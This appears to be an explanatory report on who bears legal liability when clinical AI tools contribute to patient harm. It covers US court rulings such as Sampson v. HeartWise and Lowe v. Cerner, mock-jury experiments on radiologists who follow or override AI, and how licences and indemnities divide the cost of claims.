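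Experiments also leave out many of the conditions clinicians work in. A radiologist can normally compare old scans, ask a colleague or ring the ward, but may also face interruptions and a long queue. Most of the experiments lasted a few sessions, too short to show whether people stop checking after a year of reliable results, or lose some of their skill.

Studies of routine care avoid some of these problems, but the system's errors are hard to identify in them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 randomised trial with real patients, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A computer classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot from those of doctors who didn't. This suggests that doctors weren't copying much, but the result would have been the same if they had ignored the chatbot. The comparison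 also doesn't show how often the chatbot was wrong, or whether doctors noticed its errors.

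## What courts have decided

Courts have rarely had to decide whether a manufacturer escapes liability because a clinician made the final decision. The two American appeal rulings that come closest reached different results. In *Sampson v. HeartWise*, the Alabama Supreme Court rejected a negligence claim against the company behind a heart-screening program, partly because diagnosis was the clinic's job. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a federal appeals court allowed a claim against a software company over a misleading order screen to go to trial, even though a surgeon had approved the order. Neither case involved an AI like the one in the head-scan example, and neither had gone before a jury when the courts ruled.

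### Mello and Guha's review

Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, some of them outside medicine. In their journal article, *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), they described the signals from these cases as "somewhat faint". Few decisions concerned AI, but Mello told Stanford's Scope blog that there were enough on conventional software to suggest how courts would approach AI.

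They sorted the medical cases into three groups. In one, the software manages care or resources, and the patient sues the company that made it or the hospital that maintained it. This group includes *Lowe* and *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, in which the hospital allegedly failed to update the software on a surgical microscope. The *Ambrose* claim could proceed as ordinary negligence instead of malpractice because it wasn't about medical judgment.

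Another group of cases concerns software that a clinician consults before making a decision. *Sampson* is the main example, and a claim over the head-scan AI would also belong to this group. Some courts have let negligence claims against the software company proceed. In one case outside medicine, the court dismissed design claims because it did not consider an algorithm a product and thought liability might interfere with free speech.

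The remaining cases involve software inside a device. In *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, someone made a mistake while reprogramming an infusion pump, and the patient received a lethal dose of morphine. The suit named the physicians, a technician and the clinic.

Patients often struggle to identify the specific flaw in the software, a problem that has little to do with override. Suing the clinician instead is also difficult, because if a model works well for most patients and badly for a few, it is hard to prove that the clinician should have distrusted it for a particular patient. A patient whose bleed was missed could therefore lose against the manufacturer for not finding the flaw, and against the radiologist because nobody could have known about it.

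Mello and Guha also found that courts don't seem to distinguish AI from other software. Rulings about an order screen or a set of screening rules could therefore influence cases about a neural network.

### A heart screen that came back normal

In August 2015, Joshua Sampson, 29, visited a HeartWise clinic in Albertville, Alabama. His father had died of a congenital heart defect the previous December, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. The court's opinion, on Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* page, describes what happened next.

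Two family doctors owned the clinic and licensed the screening program from HeartWise. Their staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise's headquarters in Texas. Employees there entered them into software that compared each result with a set of screening rules and labelled it normal or abnormal. No doctor at HeartWise checked the report before it went back to the clinic.

One of the tests was a limited ultrasound of the heart's left ventricle, and the report listed the measurements as normal. A doctor at the clinic testified that nobody interpreted the images before Sampson died, and that he did not believe HeartWise had received them. The clinic's doctors had the final say over Sampson's care, but they had not looked at the images themselves.

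In September, a nurse practitioner went through the report with Sampson and advised him to lose weight, exercise and stop using tobacco. His mother testified that he asked whether he was healthy and could go on with his life, and that the nurse practitioner said yes. Seventeen days later he collapsed and died. A private autopsy attributed his death to an arrhythmia caused by hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital disease of the heart muscle.

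His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued HeartWise, the clinic and the doctors. The trial court ended the whole case before trial. In May 2023, the Alabama Supreme Court revived half of it:

| Claim | Result on appeal | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, against HeartWise | Failed | Several, including that interpretation was not its task |
| Fraud, against HeartWise | Revived | A jury could find that Sampson relied on its website |
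| Negligence, against the clinic and doctors | Revived | They had never asked the trial court to dismiss it |
| Fraud, against the clinic | Failed | He saw its sign and brochure only after arriving |

### How much the licence mattered

HeartWise argued that it had no duty to diagnose or treat Sampson. It cited the licence, under which the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". Alicia Sampson replied that HeartWise had taken on a duty to get its reports right, because it knew that the clinic would rely on them and that a mistake could injure a patient.

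The court used the licence to decide which tasks were HeartWise's. The company had to supply the software, enter the data correctly and return the report, while the doctors had to interpret it and make the diagnosis. The court agreed that a mistake in the report could foreseeably injure a patient, and said HeartWise would have been responsible for entering the wrong data or using inaccurate screening rules. But the complaint alleged neither mistake. It accused HeartWise of misinterpreting the tests, missing the disease and failing to refer Sampson to a cardiologist, which the court considered the doctors' work.

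The widow's evidence was also weak. Neither of her experts testified that the report should have flagged a problem, given the tests the clinic had performed. Her cardiologist said the program was designed for people in their fifties and the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through it. He added that he was not criticising HeartWise.

On appeal, her lawyers argued that HeartWise had chosen an inadequate set of tests. This negligent design claim might have been her best, but it wasn't in the complaint and the experts had not supported it. The court also held that her allegations concerned medical care, which Alabama's malpractice statute governs, and she had conceded that the statute didn't apply to HeartWise. None of the nine justices dissented from this part of the ruling.

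Some summaries overstate the licence's effect. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* gives the licence as the only reason HeartWise owed no duty over interpreting scans and making diagnoses. Mello and Guha add that HeartWise wasn't a healthcare provider under state law, but they don't mention that the design claim and the evidence were missing. They also write that the software wrongly classified Sampson as normal, which nobody had established.

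The licence's clause about who made the final decision helped HeartWise most against the accusation that it should have acted as Sampson's doctor. Without the clause, the widow's claim would probably still have failed because she had no evidence of a mistake by HeartWise. The court's list of HeartWise's responsibilities suggests that a properly pleaded claim could have gone forward despite the clause if an expert had shown that the screening rules mislabelled the ultrasound result.

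The manufacturer of a head-scan AI would have more trouble with this defence. HeartWise's software applied rules to other people's measurements, whereas the head-scan AI examines the image itself and reports whether it shows a bleed. Its manufacturer could still argue that the radiologist makes the final interpretation, but could hardly claim that the product doesn't interpret scans.

### The claims that went back to the trial court

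HeartWise said in its brochure that its assessment "[e]liminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis" for conditions including heart disease. In court, the company described the same program as a screening tool that did not diagnose any condition. Alicia Sampson alleged that the advertising had led her husband to rely on the program.

The court ruled narrowly on the fraud claim, finding enough evidence for a jury to decide whether Sampson had relied on the HeartWise website. His sister, a nurse, had recommended the clinic. His mother testified that the family looked at the website before deciding, but also that he would have gone on his sister's advice alone. Justice Cook disagreed with the ruling, noting that on the clinic's form, Sampson wrote "Sister" when asked how he had heard of it and left the "internet" box blank. The court did not decide whether the advertising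 was false or had caused the death, because HeartWise had not raised those points in time. If the widow wins, the damages will be punitive, the only kind Alabama allows for wrongful death.

A clause about final decisions offers little defense against a claim like this one, which concerns what the company told the public. Such a claim would seldom help a patient with a head injury, who is unlikely to have read the manufacturer's website before treatment.

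The court revived the negligence claim against the doctors because they had asked for judgment only on fraud, so the trial judge had no basis for dismissing the negligence claim as well. The justices disagreed only about whether the widow should have pointed out the error to the trial judge first. Mello and Guha say instead that the claim proceeded on the allegation that the doctors should have scrutinised the software's recommendation or reached the right decision independently, but the justices expressed no view on whether a competent doctor would have accepted the report.

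### A misleading order screen

*Lowe v. Cerner* concerned software that hospitals use to enter medical orders. Michael Taylor, aged 25, had his gall bladder removed at a Virginia hospital in April 2016. He had sleep apnoea, so his surgeon, Alexandria Booth, wanted staff to monitor his blood oxygen continuously from that afternoon. The monitor's alarm would have woken him and alerted staff if the level fell.

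In the Fourth Circuit's *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), Booth entered the order at 4:34 p.m. and chose "daily" and "once" from two menus. She didn't know that "once" moved the start to 10 a.m. the next day, a default the hospital had set to suit its pharmacy. The order screen still showed 4:34 p.m., and the hospital couldn't change that display because Cerner had hard-coded it.

Before any order took effect, Booth had to approve a list of all 30 orders she had entered for Taylor. The last entry showed the correct start time. To read the details of every order, she would have had to scroll across several screens, but the software let her sign the list without doing so, and she signed it. Taylor spent the night without continuous monitoring. Booth found him unresponsive at about 10:30 the next morning, and he has permanent brain damage.

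His grandmother, Ruby Lowe, settled with the hospital and Booth's employer, then sued Cerner for $50 million. The trial judge ruled for Cerner in 2020. Yeary (2020), writing for defence lawyers, welcomed the decision and argued that a doctor's choice after the sale is not a defect for which the manufacturer is liable. The hospital had configured the system itself and used it for six years before the injury.

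Two years later, the appeals court reversed the ruling by two votes to one. It held that a jury could find two design defects: a screen that displayed the wrong start time, and a list that a doctor could approve without reading. One of Lowe's experts relied on an industry usability standard that includes "forgiveness", meaning software should warn users about likely errors and make it easy to recover from them. Cerner cited its software's federal certification for safety-enhanced design, but this did not end the claim because a patient in Virginia can also prove a defect through industry standards or users' reasonable expectations.

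In 2009, a doctor at another hospital complained to Cerner that the software had moved the start of a patient's medication to the next day. In response, Cerner made the start time a brighter colour on that hospital's screens. The appeals court considered the complaint enough evidence that Cerner knew of the danger, so Lowe's claim for failure to warn could also go to trial.

### The surgeon's signature

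Cerner said other people had caused the injury. Booth had signed the list, the nurses had missed a check of Taylor's vital signs, and the staff had not acted on the anaesthetist's handwritten note asking for the same monitoring. The trial judge had agreed that Lowe's experts needed to rule out these other causes.

The appeals court held that this was a mistake about Virginia law. Lowe had to show only that Cerner's negligence was one of the causes. To establish a superseding cause, Cerner would have to prove that its own negligence had not contributed "in the slightest degree". An act that the manufacturer's own negligence set in motion can't be a superseding cause. The court did not decide whether Booth's signature was such an act, and left Cerner free to argue at trial that it was not.

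Judge Wilkinson, dissenting, thought this was simply hospital negligence and that the family had sued the manufacturer because it could pay. Staff had placed orders with the software for six years without mishap, and the summary screen had displayed the right time. Boranian (2022), a defence lawyer, made the same point about the display. Wilkinson also worried that a sympathetic jury would award money on weak evidence, and that such lawsuits would discourage companies from making products that improve care.

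The dissent's point about causation is reasonable, since the staff had already failed to act on one request for monitoring and might not have acted on Booth's either. But the list is a poor example of a meaningful override, because a busy surgeon had to find one wrong time among the details of 30 orders just after the previous screen had shown her the right time. A manufacturer whose product fills in a radiology report for the radiologist to sign could face the same criticism, especially if the signature also covers findings that appear only after scrolling.

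Lowe's experts could also point to a specific field on a screen, say what it should have shown and cite a standard. The review found that many other cases lacked this kind of evidence. The fault behind a false "no bleed" is harder to identify because it may lie somewhere among millions of numerical weights. The patient in the missed-bleed case may therefore do better to challenge the parts of the product around the model, such as a report that the radiologist can sign without opening the scan, or software that accepts thick-slice scans without a warning.

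### Rulings on whether software is a product

The appeals court in *Lowe* applied product liability law to Cerner's software without discussing whether software is a product. Virginia handles such claims under negligence, so the question mattered less there than it would in a state with strict liability. Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023) described the decision as a sign that the question was far from settled.

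Most of the newer rulings come from outside medicine. Mello told the Scope blog that a court had already treated autonomous-driving software as a product. Lanphear finds that the traditional reluctance to treat software as a product is weakening, and describes three approaches.

In 2023, a federal court in California hearing claims about social media addiction considered the platforms' features, such as parental controls, one at a time and asked whether each resembled something tangible. In *T.V. v. Grindr* (2024), a federal court in Florida looked at a dating app as a whole and held that it was a product because the company had designed it, mass-marketed it and profited from it. Lanphear objects that the same is true of books and newspapers. Other courts allow product claims about the software's design but not about the content it delivers.

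The third approach could matter most for decision support. A manufacturer might describe "no bleed" as content, a statement that a radiologist is free to disbelieve. A missing check on slice thickness would be harder to describe that way. Under the Florida court's reasoning, the distinction would matter little, because a commercial head-scan AI is designed, marketed and sold like any other device. These are trial-court decisions, so judges elsewhere don't have to follow them.

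### Why the case law is thin

*Sampson* was decided under Alabama law and *Lowe* under Virginia law. *Lowe* is also unpublished, so it isn't binding precedent even in the court that issued it. The court in *Lowe* ruled that a jury could hear the claims but did not decide whether Cerner was liable.

Many disputes never reach a judge. Mello, in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, notes that few negligent injuries lead to claims and that there is little evidence of software-related claims. Other disputes end in settlements, like the one between Taylor's family and the hospital. Wilkinson observed that a manufacturer that fails to get a case dismissed may settle for a large sum rather than risk a larger award. If so, the strongest claims against manufacturers tend to be missing from the written decisions, which therefore make patients' prospects look worse than they are.

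Mello still lists as an open question whether a developer owes the patient a duty when a human makes the final decision. She also notes that if clinicians do better with an AI than without one, the manufacturer can question whether the patient would have avoided injury without the product, a difficulty that will grow as the tools improve. A patient could answer that the right comparison is with a safer version of the same AI.

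### Suits over devices that use AI

Patients have begun to sue over AI-enabled devices. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by Tuoi Tre News, describes two lawsuits in Texas over the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system.

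Erin Ralph had a stroke after surgery in 2022, and Donna Fernihough had one after surgery by the same surgeon in 2023. Each says her surgery damaged a carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain. Ralph's suit, in a Dallas County court, alleges that the TruDi system "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. Fernihough's suit, in federal court in Fort Worth, alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed the system but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns Acclarent, says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any injury.

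Both suits were continuing in February 2026. That month, *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (Mealey's, 2026) reported that a federal judge in Fort Worth had told the parties to a suit over AI-guided surgical tools, probably Fernihough's, to try to resolve their dispute over exchanging evidence themselves. In July, a federal judge in Mississippi dismissed part of a man's claim against the maker of a robotic surgical navigation system but let him amend it, according to *Miss. Federal Judge Trims Claims Against Surgical Robot Maker But Allows Amendment* (Mealey's, 2026). That system may or may not use AI.

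The Texas suits could test the override argument more directly than *Sampson* or *Lowe*. A surgeon can always stop or move the instrument, but Ralph's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". If that is right and the display was wrong, the surgeon was free to override the system but had no sign that he needed to. The manufacturer would presumably answer that a surgeon should confirm the instrument's position by other means.

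The FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the system's first three years or so, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events after the company added AI. These reports are unconfirmed and can't establish what caused an injury. Manufacturers sometimes attribute such incidents to the people using the device. Medtronic, for example, told the FDA that "user confusion" explained some of the 16 reports that its AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. After *Lowe*, a patient's lawyer might ask whether the device's design caused that confusion.

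According to Lanphear, plaintiffs in lawsuits over general-purpose chatbots say that companies already had technology that could detect harmful content and end a conversation, and were using it to protect copyrighted material. They argue that failing to use similar safeguards to protect users was negligent. If courts accept this argument, a manufacturer whose head-scan AI already rejects corrupted files might find it harder to explain why the software doesn't also reject scans it reads badly.

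## How mock jurors judge clinicians who follow or override AI

Juries have decided few cases about clinical AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical ones. These experiments suggest that jurors judge a radiologist more harshly for dismissing an AI's correct warning of a bleed than for missing the same bleed without AI. They provide much less evidence about how jurors would judge the manufacturer, because in most of them the clinician is the only defendant.

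### When the AI found what the radiologist missed

The best-known experiment, by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, appeared in the journal NEJM AI in 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and 682 read about one who missed a cancer. Each person read one of five versions of the case, chosen at random, and then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. A "no" counted as siding with the patient.

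| What participants read | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, with an error rate given | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, with an error rate given | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The "AI flagged it" version of the experiment matches the wrong override in the head-scan example, and the "AI also missed it" version matches the missed bleed. In the brain-bleed case, the share of mock jurors siding with the patient was about 17 percentage points higher when the AI had correctly flagged the bleed than when there was no AI. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, the share was about six points lower than with no AI, a difference that could be due to chance. With only about 130 people per version, the experiment could also have failed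 to detect a modest real benefit to the radiologist.

Bernstein calls the effect of a correct flag an "AI penalty". In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, he suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right. That belief may partly explain the penalty, but some penalty is reasonable because a radiologist who dismisses a flag had a reason to look again that a radiologist without AI didn't have.

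Hindsight probably contributes too. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone points out an abnormality and lay jurors can see it, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained radiologist who missed it. A correct AI flag makes persuading them even harder, because it suggests that the bleed was detectable at the time.

### Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong

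Bernstein's team gave some participants either the AI's false discovery rate, which is the share of its flags that are wrong, or its false omission rate, which is the share of its "no bleed" results that are wrong. At the hospital with 100 bleeds in 1,000 scans, 130 of the Annalise software's 223 flags would be wrong, a false discovery rate of 58%. Of its 777 unflagged scans, 7 would contain a bleed, a false omission rate of 0.9%. The rates in the experiment were similar, at 50% and 1%.

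In the brain-bleed case, both figures helped the radiologist. Among people who read that the AI had flagged the bleed, learning that half of its flags were false cut support for the patient from 72.9% to 48.8%, a level not significantly different from that with no AI. Among those who read that the AI had also missed the bleed, learning the 1% figure cut support from 50% to 34%. In the cancer case, the changes were six or seven points, small enough to be due to chance in groups of this size.

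The researchers suggest that reminding people of the AI's imperfection makes them more forgiving of the radiologist. This explanation fits the 50% figure well, but the 1% figure makes the AI look nearly perfect. Participants may instead have reasoned that a bleed missed by such a reliable system must have been very hard to see. The same reasoning might help the manufacturer, but nobody asked participants about the manufacturer.

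In a real trial, the lawyers would argue about which figures the jury should hear. The false discovery rate and the false omission rate both depend on how common bleeds are. If only 20 of the 1,000 scans had a bleed, the same software would have a false discovery rate of 88% and a false omission rate of about 0.2%. The patient's lawyer might prefer to say that the software misses 7 bleeds in 100, which describes the same product but sounds much worse than a false omission rate below 1%.

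The rate also depends on which misses count. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* gives a breast screening example in which an AI would have ruled out 85,220 exams, 223 of them from women with cancer, for a false omission rate of 0.26%. But radiologists had also missed 82 of those cancers, and excluding them lowers the rate to 0.17%. A radiologist's lawyer would want the jury to hear about the 82, since they are evidence that other competent readers miss the same things.

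### Reading the scan twice

In a study published in Nature Health in March 2026, Bernstein's group next tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects mock jurors' judgments. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who arrived at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The treating doctor needed to rule out bleeding before giving t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can make a bleed much worse. The AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient received the drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

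The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* compared two versions of a malpractice case. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and 106 of 142 mock jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI and then again with the AI's result, reaching the same wrong conclusion both times, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) sided with the patient. The second figure is close to the result for cases without AI, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

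According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI. That explanation fits this case poorly, because the radiologist rejected the AI's answer. A simpler explanation is that someone who looks twice seems more careful. The experiment can't separate the effect of the extra look from the effect of forming an opinion before seeing the AI's result. A third version, in which the radiologist looked twice after seeing the flag, would have helped distinguish them.

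A hospital could therefore reduce its radiologists' legal risk without making patients any safer. The researchers expect double reading to improve accuracy, but they didn't measure it, and earlier trials of reading first offer little support for that expectation.

The study also does not show whether double reading would help a radiologist when the AI misses the bleed. It could hurt a radiologist who first recorded a suspected bleed and then withdrew it after seeing "no bleed", because the patient's lawyer could use the log as clear evidence that the radiologist had been right and then deferred to the software.

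### Accepting and rejecting treatment advice

Under the 2019 framework of Price, Gerke and Cohen, a physician who gives the usual treatment isn't liable, whatever the AI recommended. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested whether lay people agree. They used the framework's example of a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommends either the standard chemotherapy dose or five times as much, the physician accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, so a low rating suggests a higher risk of liability.

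The researchers ran the experiment in March 2020 and analysed answers from 1,356 US adults. All three researchers, together with others, later repeated it with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, and reported the results in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*.

| AI's advice | Physician's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
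|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepts | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejects | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose | Accepts | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose | Rejects | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

When the AI recommended the standard dose, all four groups thought it more reasonable to accept the advice than to reject it, as the framework predicts. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, the Americans surveyed in 2020 rated rejecting the advice slightly less reasonable than accepting it, and the later groups' ratings of the two choices did not differ significantly. These results contradict the framework, which predicts that rejecting nonstandard advice protects the physician.

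In the first and last rows, which show the AI's influence most clearly, the physician gives the standard dose and the patient is harmed. Among Americans in 2020, the physician's rating was 5.77 if the AI had recommended that dose and 4.55 if it had not. By 2023 the gap had shrunk from 1.22 points to 0.42. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, although the wording of the question also changed slightly. The 2023 answers may also be out of date, because far more US physicians now use AI.

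Because the patient was always harmed in these scenarios, the AI was wrong whenever the physician accepted its advice and right whenever the physician rejected it. Participants may therefore have penalised physicians for rejecting correct advice, not for overriding AI in itself. A real jury would have the same bias, because patients don't sue over overrides that worked.

### From a short story to a trial

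The participants in these AI experiments read a short description and decided alone. At a trial, jurors would hear the radiologist testify, listen to experts disagree about whether a competent reader would have found the bleed, and then have to reach a verdict together. *Diverging Decisions?* simulated deliberation by having mock jurors record their own preferred verdicts and then giving them 30 minutes to reach a unanimous one. Deliberation might shrink the AI penalty if one juror asked how many of the flags were false, or enlarge it if most jurors began by trusting the AI.

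Participants judged only whether the clinician had acted reasonably. A real patient must also prove causation, so the 72.9% figure is not the chance that a radiologist would lose such a case. Differences between versions are more informative because the same simplifications applied to every version. These differences matter even though most claims settle, because lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind.

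### Blaming the manufacturer or the hospital

Bernstein's experiments show an added risk for clinicians but do not show a reduced risk for manufacturers. Participants could not assign fault to the manufacturer, and someone who decided against the radiologist might also have found the AI defective if asked. Moreover, the AI penalty appeared only when the AI was right, and the patient then has little to sue the manufacturer for. When the AI also missed the bleed, the patient might have a claim against the manufacturer, but the AI's involvement made no clear difference to how participants judged the radiologist.

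In a medical scenario in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants rated how much they blamed an AI system, its developer and the organisation using it. They blamed both the developer and the organisation more if the patient died, but the increase was larger for the organisation. The experiment measured moral blame, though, and did not ask participants to divide a fixed sum of damages.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how much people blame the hospital in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*. In their second experiment, about 600 people, mostly in Britain and the United States, read about an injury involving an AI, a physician or both. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes the three ways the physician and the AI worked together. The table gives average ratings, and higher numbers mean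 more blame or a greater likelihood of legal action.

| Who made the decision | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of legal action against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 4.62 |
| AI, with limited physician oversight | 5.68 | 4.64 |
| AI first, then physician review | 5.38 | 4.34 |
| Physician combining the AI's input with an independent assessment | 4.87 | 4.09 |
| Physician alone | 4.82 | 3.72 |

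Adding a physician who only oversaw or reviewed the AI's work did not significantly reduce the responsibility participants assigned to the hospital. That responsibility fell clearly only when the physician made an independent assessment. The likelihood of legal action also fell in that case, but the drop was not statistically significant. Participants seem to have distinguished a nominal override from a meaningful one, a distinction some licence terms do not make. The experiment did not test whether the public would judge a manufacturer in the same way.

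In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 136 US clinicians to rate how responsible five parties were when an AI wrote a prescription that harmed a patient: the AI's developer, the regulator, the health system, the patient's clinician and the patient. On average, the clinicians gave the three organisations more responsibility than the two individuals in every scenario. The gap was smallest when the AI had low confidence and passed the case to a clinician, who approved the prescription, so in this survey deferral moved some responsibility to the clinician.

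That average probably understates how much responsibility the respondents placed on the clinician, because it combines the clinician with the patient, whom they blamed least. The respondents were also judging people like themselves, and most came from a single university-associated hospital system. When the AI made an error on a case it hadn't deferred, they held its developer more responsible if the AI had been highly confident than if it had been unsure, although deferral can't catch confident errors.

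The public may be harder on clinicians. In *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care*, more than 80% of participants said that a mental health professional working with AI would be responsible for a medical error. Asked who should ensure that the program was safe, 45.8% chose the company that made it, the most common answer, and 27% chose the professional. People can evidently expect a company to make its product safe and still blame the clinician when something goes wrong. A jury instructed on product liability would have to consider the company's part separately.

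Dina, Tent and colleagues (2026) note in *From Assistance to Autonomy* that little research has measured how lay people shift responsibility between parties as AI becomes more autonomous. They plan to ask about 300 Romanian adults to divide responsibility among the surgeon, the hospital, the AI developer and unavoidable medical uncertainty. They had not yet collected data when they published the plan in September.

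### The incentive to order extra tests

Defensive medicine means ordering tests or treatment mainly to avoid being sued. A radiologist who is fairly sure a flag is false can dismiss it and risk the AI penalty, or recommend another scan. Grayson Baird, who worked on both of Bernstein's experiments, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". Further tests cause the patient worry and discomfort, and raise healthcare costs for everyone.

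None of the mock-jury experiments measured whether radiologists order more tests. The prediction is plausible, and two radiologists in Kim and colleagues' aneurysm study said they would feel this pressure. *Explainability matters* (2025), an analysis of liability rules in healthcare, also concludes that following the AI appears to be legally safer.

Some of these tests would be worthwhile. In the Moscow hospitals, ordering another scan for every flag that a radiologist's report contradicted would have found one missed bleed for about every 25 scans, which many doctors would consider good medicine. But about a third of the scans in that study showed a bleed. In an outpatient clinic, where bleeds are rare, finding each missed bleed could take far more scans.

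Extra caution can also harm the patient directly. Clots cause most strokes, and t-PA works best when given early. If a false flag leads a radiologist to ask for another scan before ruling out a bleed, a patient who needs the drug may get it too late. That patient could also sue, but none of the experiments tested how jurors would judge a radiologist who deferred to a false alarm.

In some fields, a further test can't settle a disagreement between a physician and an AI. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about their legal position if their assessment differed from an AI's. One raised the case of a suicide-risk tool that flags a patient whom the psychiatrist then interviews. If the psychiatrist disagrees with the tool, the defensive choice might be to admit a patient who doesn't need hospital care.

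If the manufacturer lowers the cutoff for flagging bleeds to reduce its exposure to claims over missed ones, radiologists get more false alarms. For each one, they must choose between ordering an extra test and overriding the AI, and a jury might hold the override against them.

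## Contracts, insurance and systems that act without a clinician

Hospitals and manufacturers usually agree in the software licence how to divide the cost of claims, long before a case reaches a jury. Their ability to pay may then depend on their insurers. If a product acts without a clinician, its manufacturer cannot argue that a human made the decision, and a few manufacturers of such products say they accept liability themselves.

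### What a licence can shift

A final-judgment clause states that the clinician decides on the patient's care, as HeartWise's licence did in *Sampson*. A disclaimer denies any promise that the software's output is accurate. A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other, often to the fees paid over the previous year. If a hospital signs an indemnity clause covering claims "arising from clinical decisions", it has probably agreed to cover nearly every claim over a head-scan AI, because a radiologist signs every report.

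Most licences are confidential, but Utah publishes its contracts with companies that test AI there. One is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions, must hold the state agencies "harmless from any claims, liabilities, damages, losses, or expenses" arising from its work in the pilot. Utah could insist on this because Doctronic needed the state's permission to operate.

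Hospitals may have some bargaining power too. Mello and Guha described a buyer's market in 2024, with many AI developers competing for hospital contracts and patient data. They suggested that contracts could require a minimum level of insurance and make developers disclose how they validated the model. A small rural hospital probably has less room to negotiate than a large chain.

The table uses the earlier example of a $1 million loss from the missed bleed, in a state with joint and several liability. The radiologist, whom the hospital employs, is 70% at fault, and the manufacturer is 30% at fault. The hospital pays $100,000 a year for the software. The table assumes that the hospital and the manufacturer can both pay, that the patient collects from each only its own share, and that any indemnity clearly covers the indemnified party's own negligence. Courts often require a contract to state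 that coverage explicitly.

| Indemnity in the licence | Hospital's final cost | Manufacturer's final cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $700,000 | $300,000 |
| Hospital covers the manufacturer in full | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Manufacturer covers the hospital in full | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Manufacturer covers the hospital, up to one year's fees | $600,000 | $400,000 |

The patient receives $1 million in every row. In the last row, the cap limits what the manufacturer owes the hospital but not the $300,000 it owes the patient. If the patient instead collected the full $1 million from the hospital, and the cap covered every claim the hospital could bring, the manufacturer would pay only $100,000. A hospital that negotiates a generous indemnity but overlooks the cap may gain very little.

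### When the terms bind the patient

A contract ordinarily binds only the parties who agreed to it, and patients are not parties to a hospital's software licence. Under the 1998 Restatement, disclaimers and limits on remedies also do not reduce an otherwise valid product liability claim for personal injury from a new product. The licence can still matter as evidence, as it did in *Sampson*.

Patients who deal with the software directly have to accept the company's terms themselves. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, which summarises a commentary by Mello, Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for harm caused by its products. A company that removes the clinician can therefore no longer use the clinician's involvement as a defence, but it may be able to rely on a disclaimer the patient has accepted.

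A court might refuse to enforce such a disclaimer. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court struck down a release that a hospital required a patient to sign on admission, partly because someone who needs treatment cannot realistically bargain. Utah's courts do not have to follow that decision, and a person renewing a routine prescription online has more choice than a patient being admitted to hospital.

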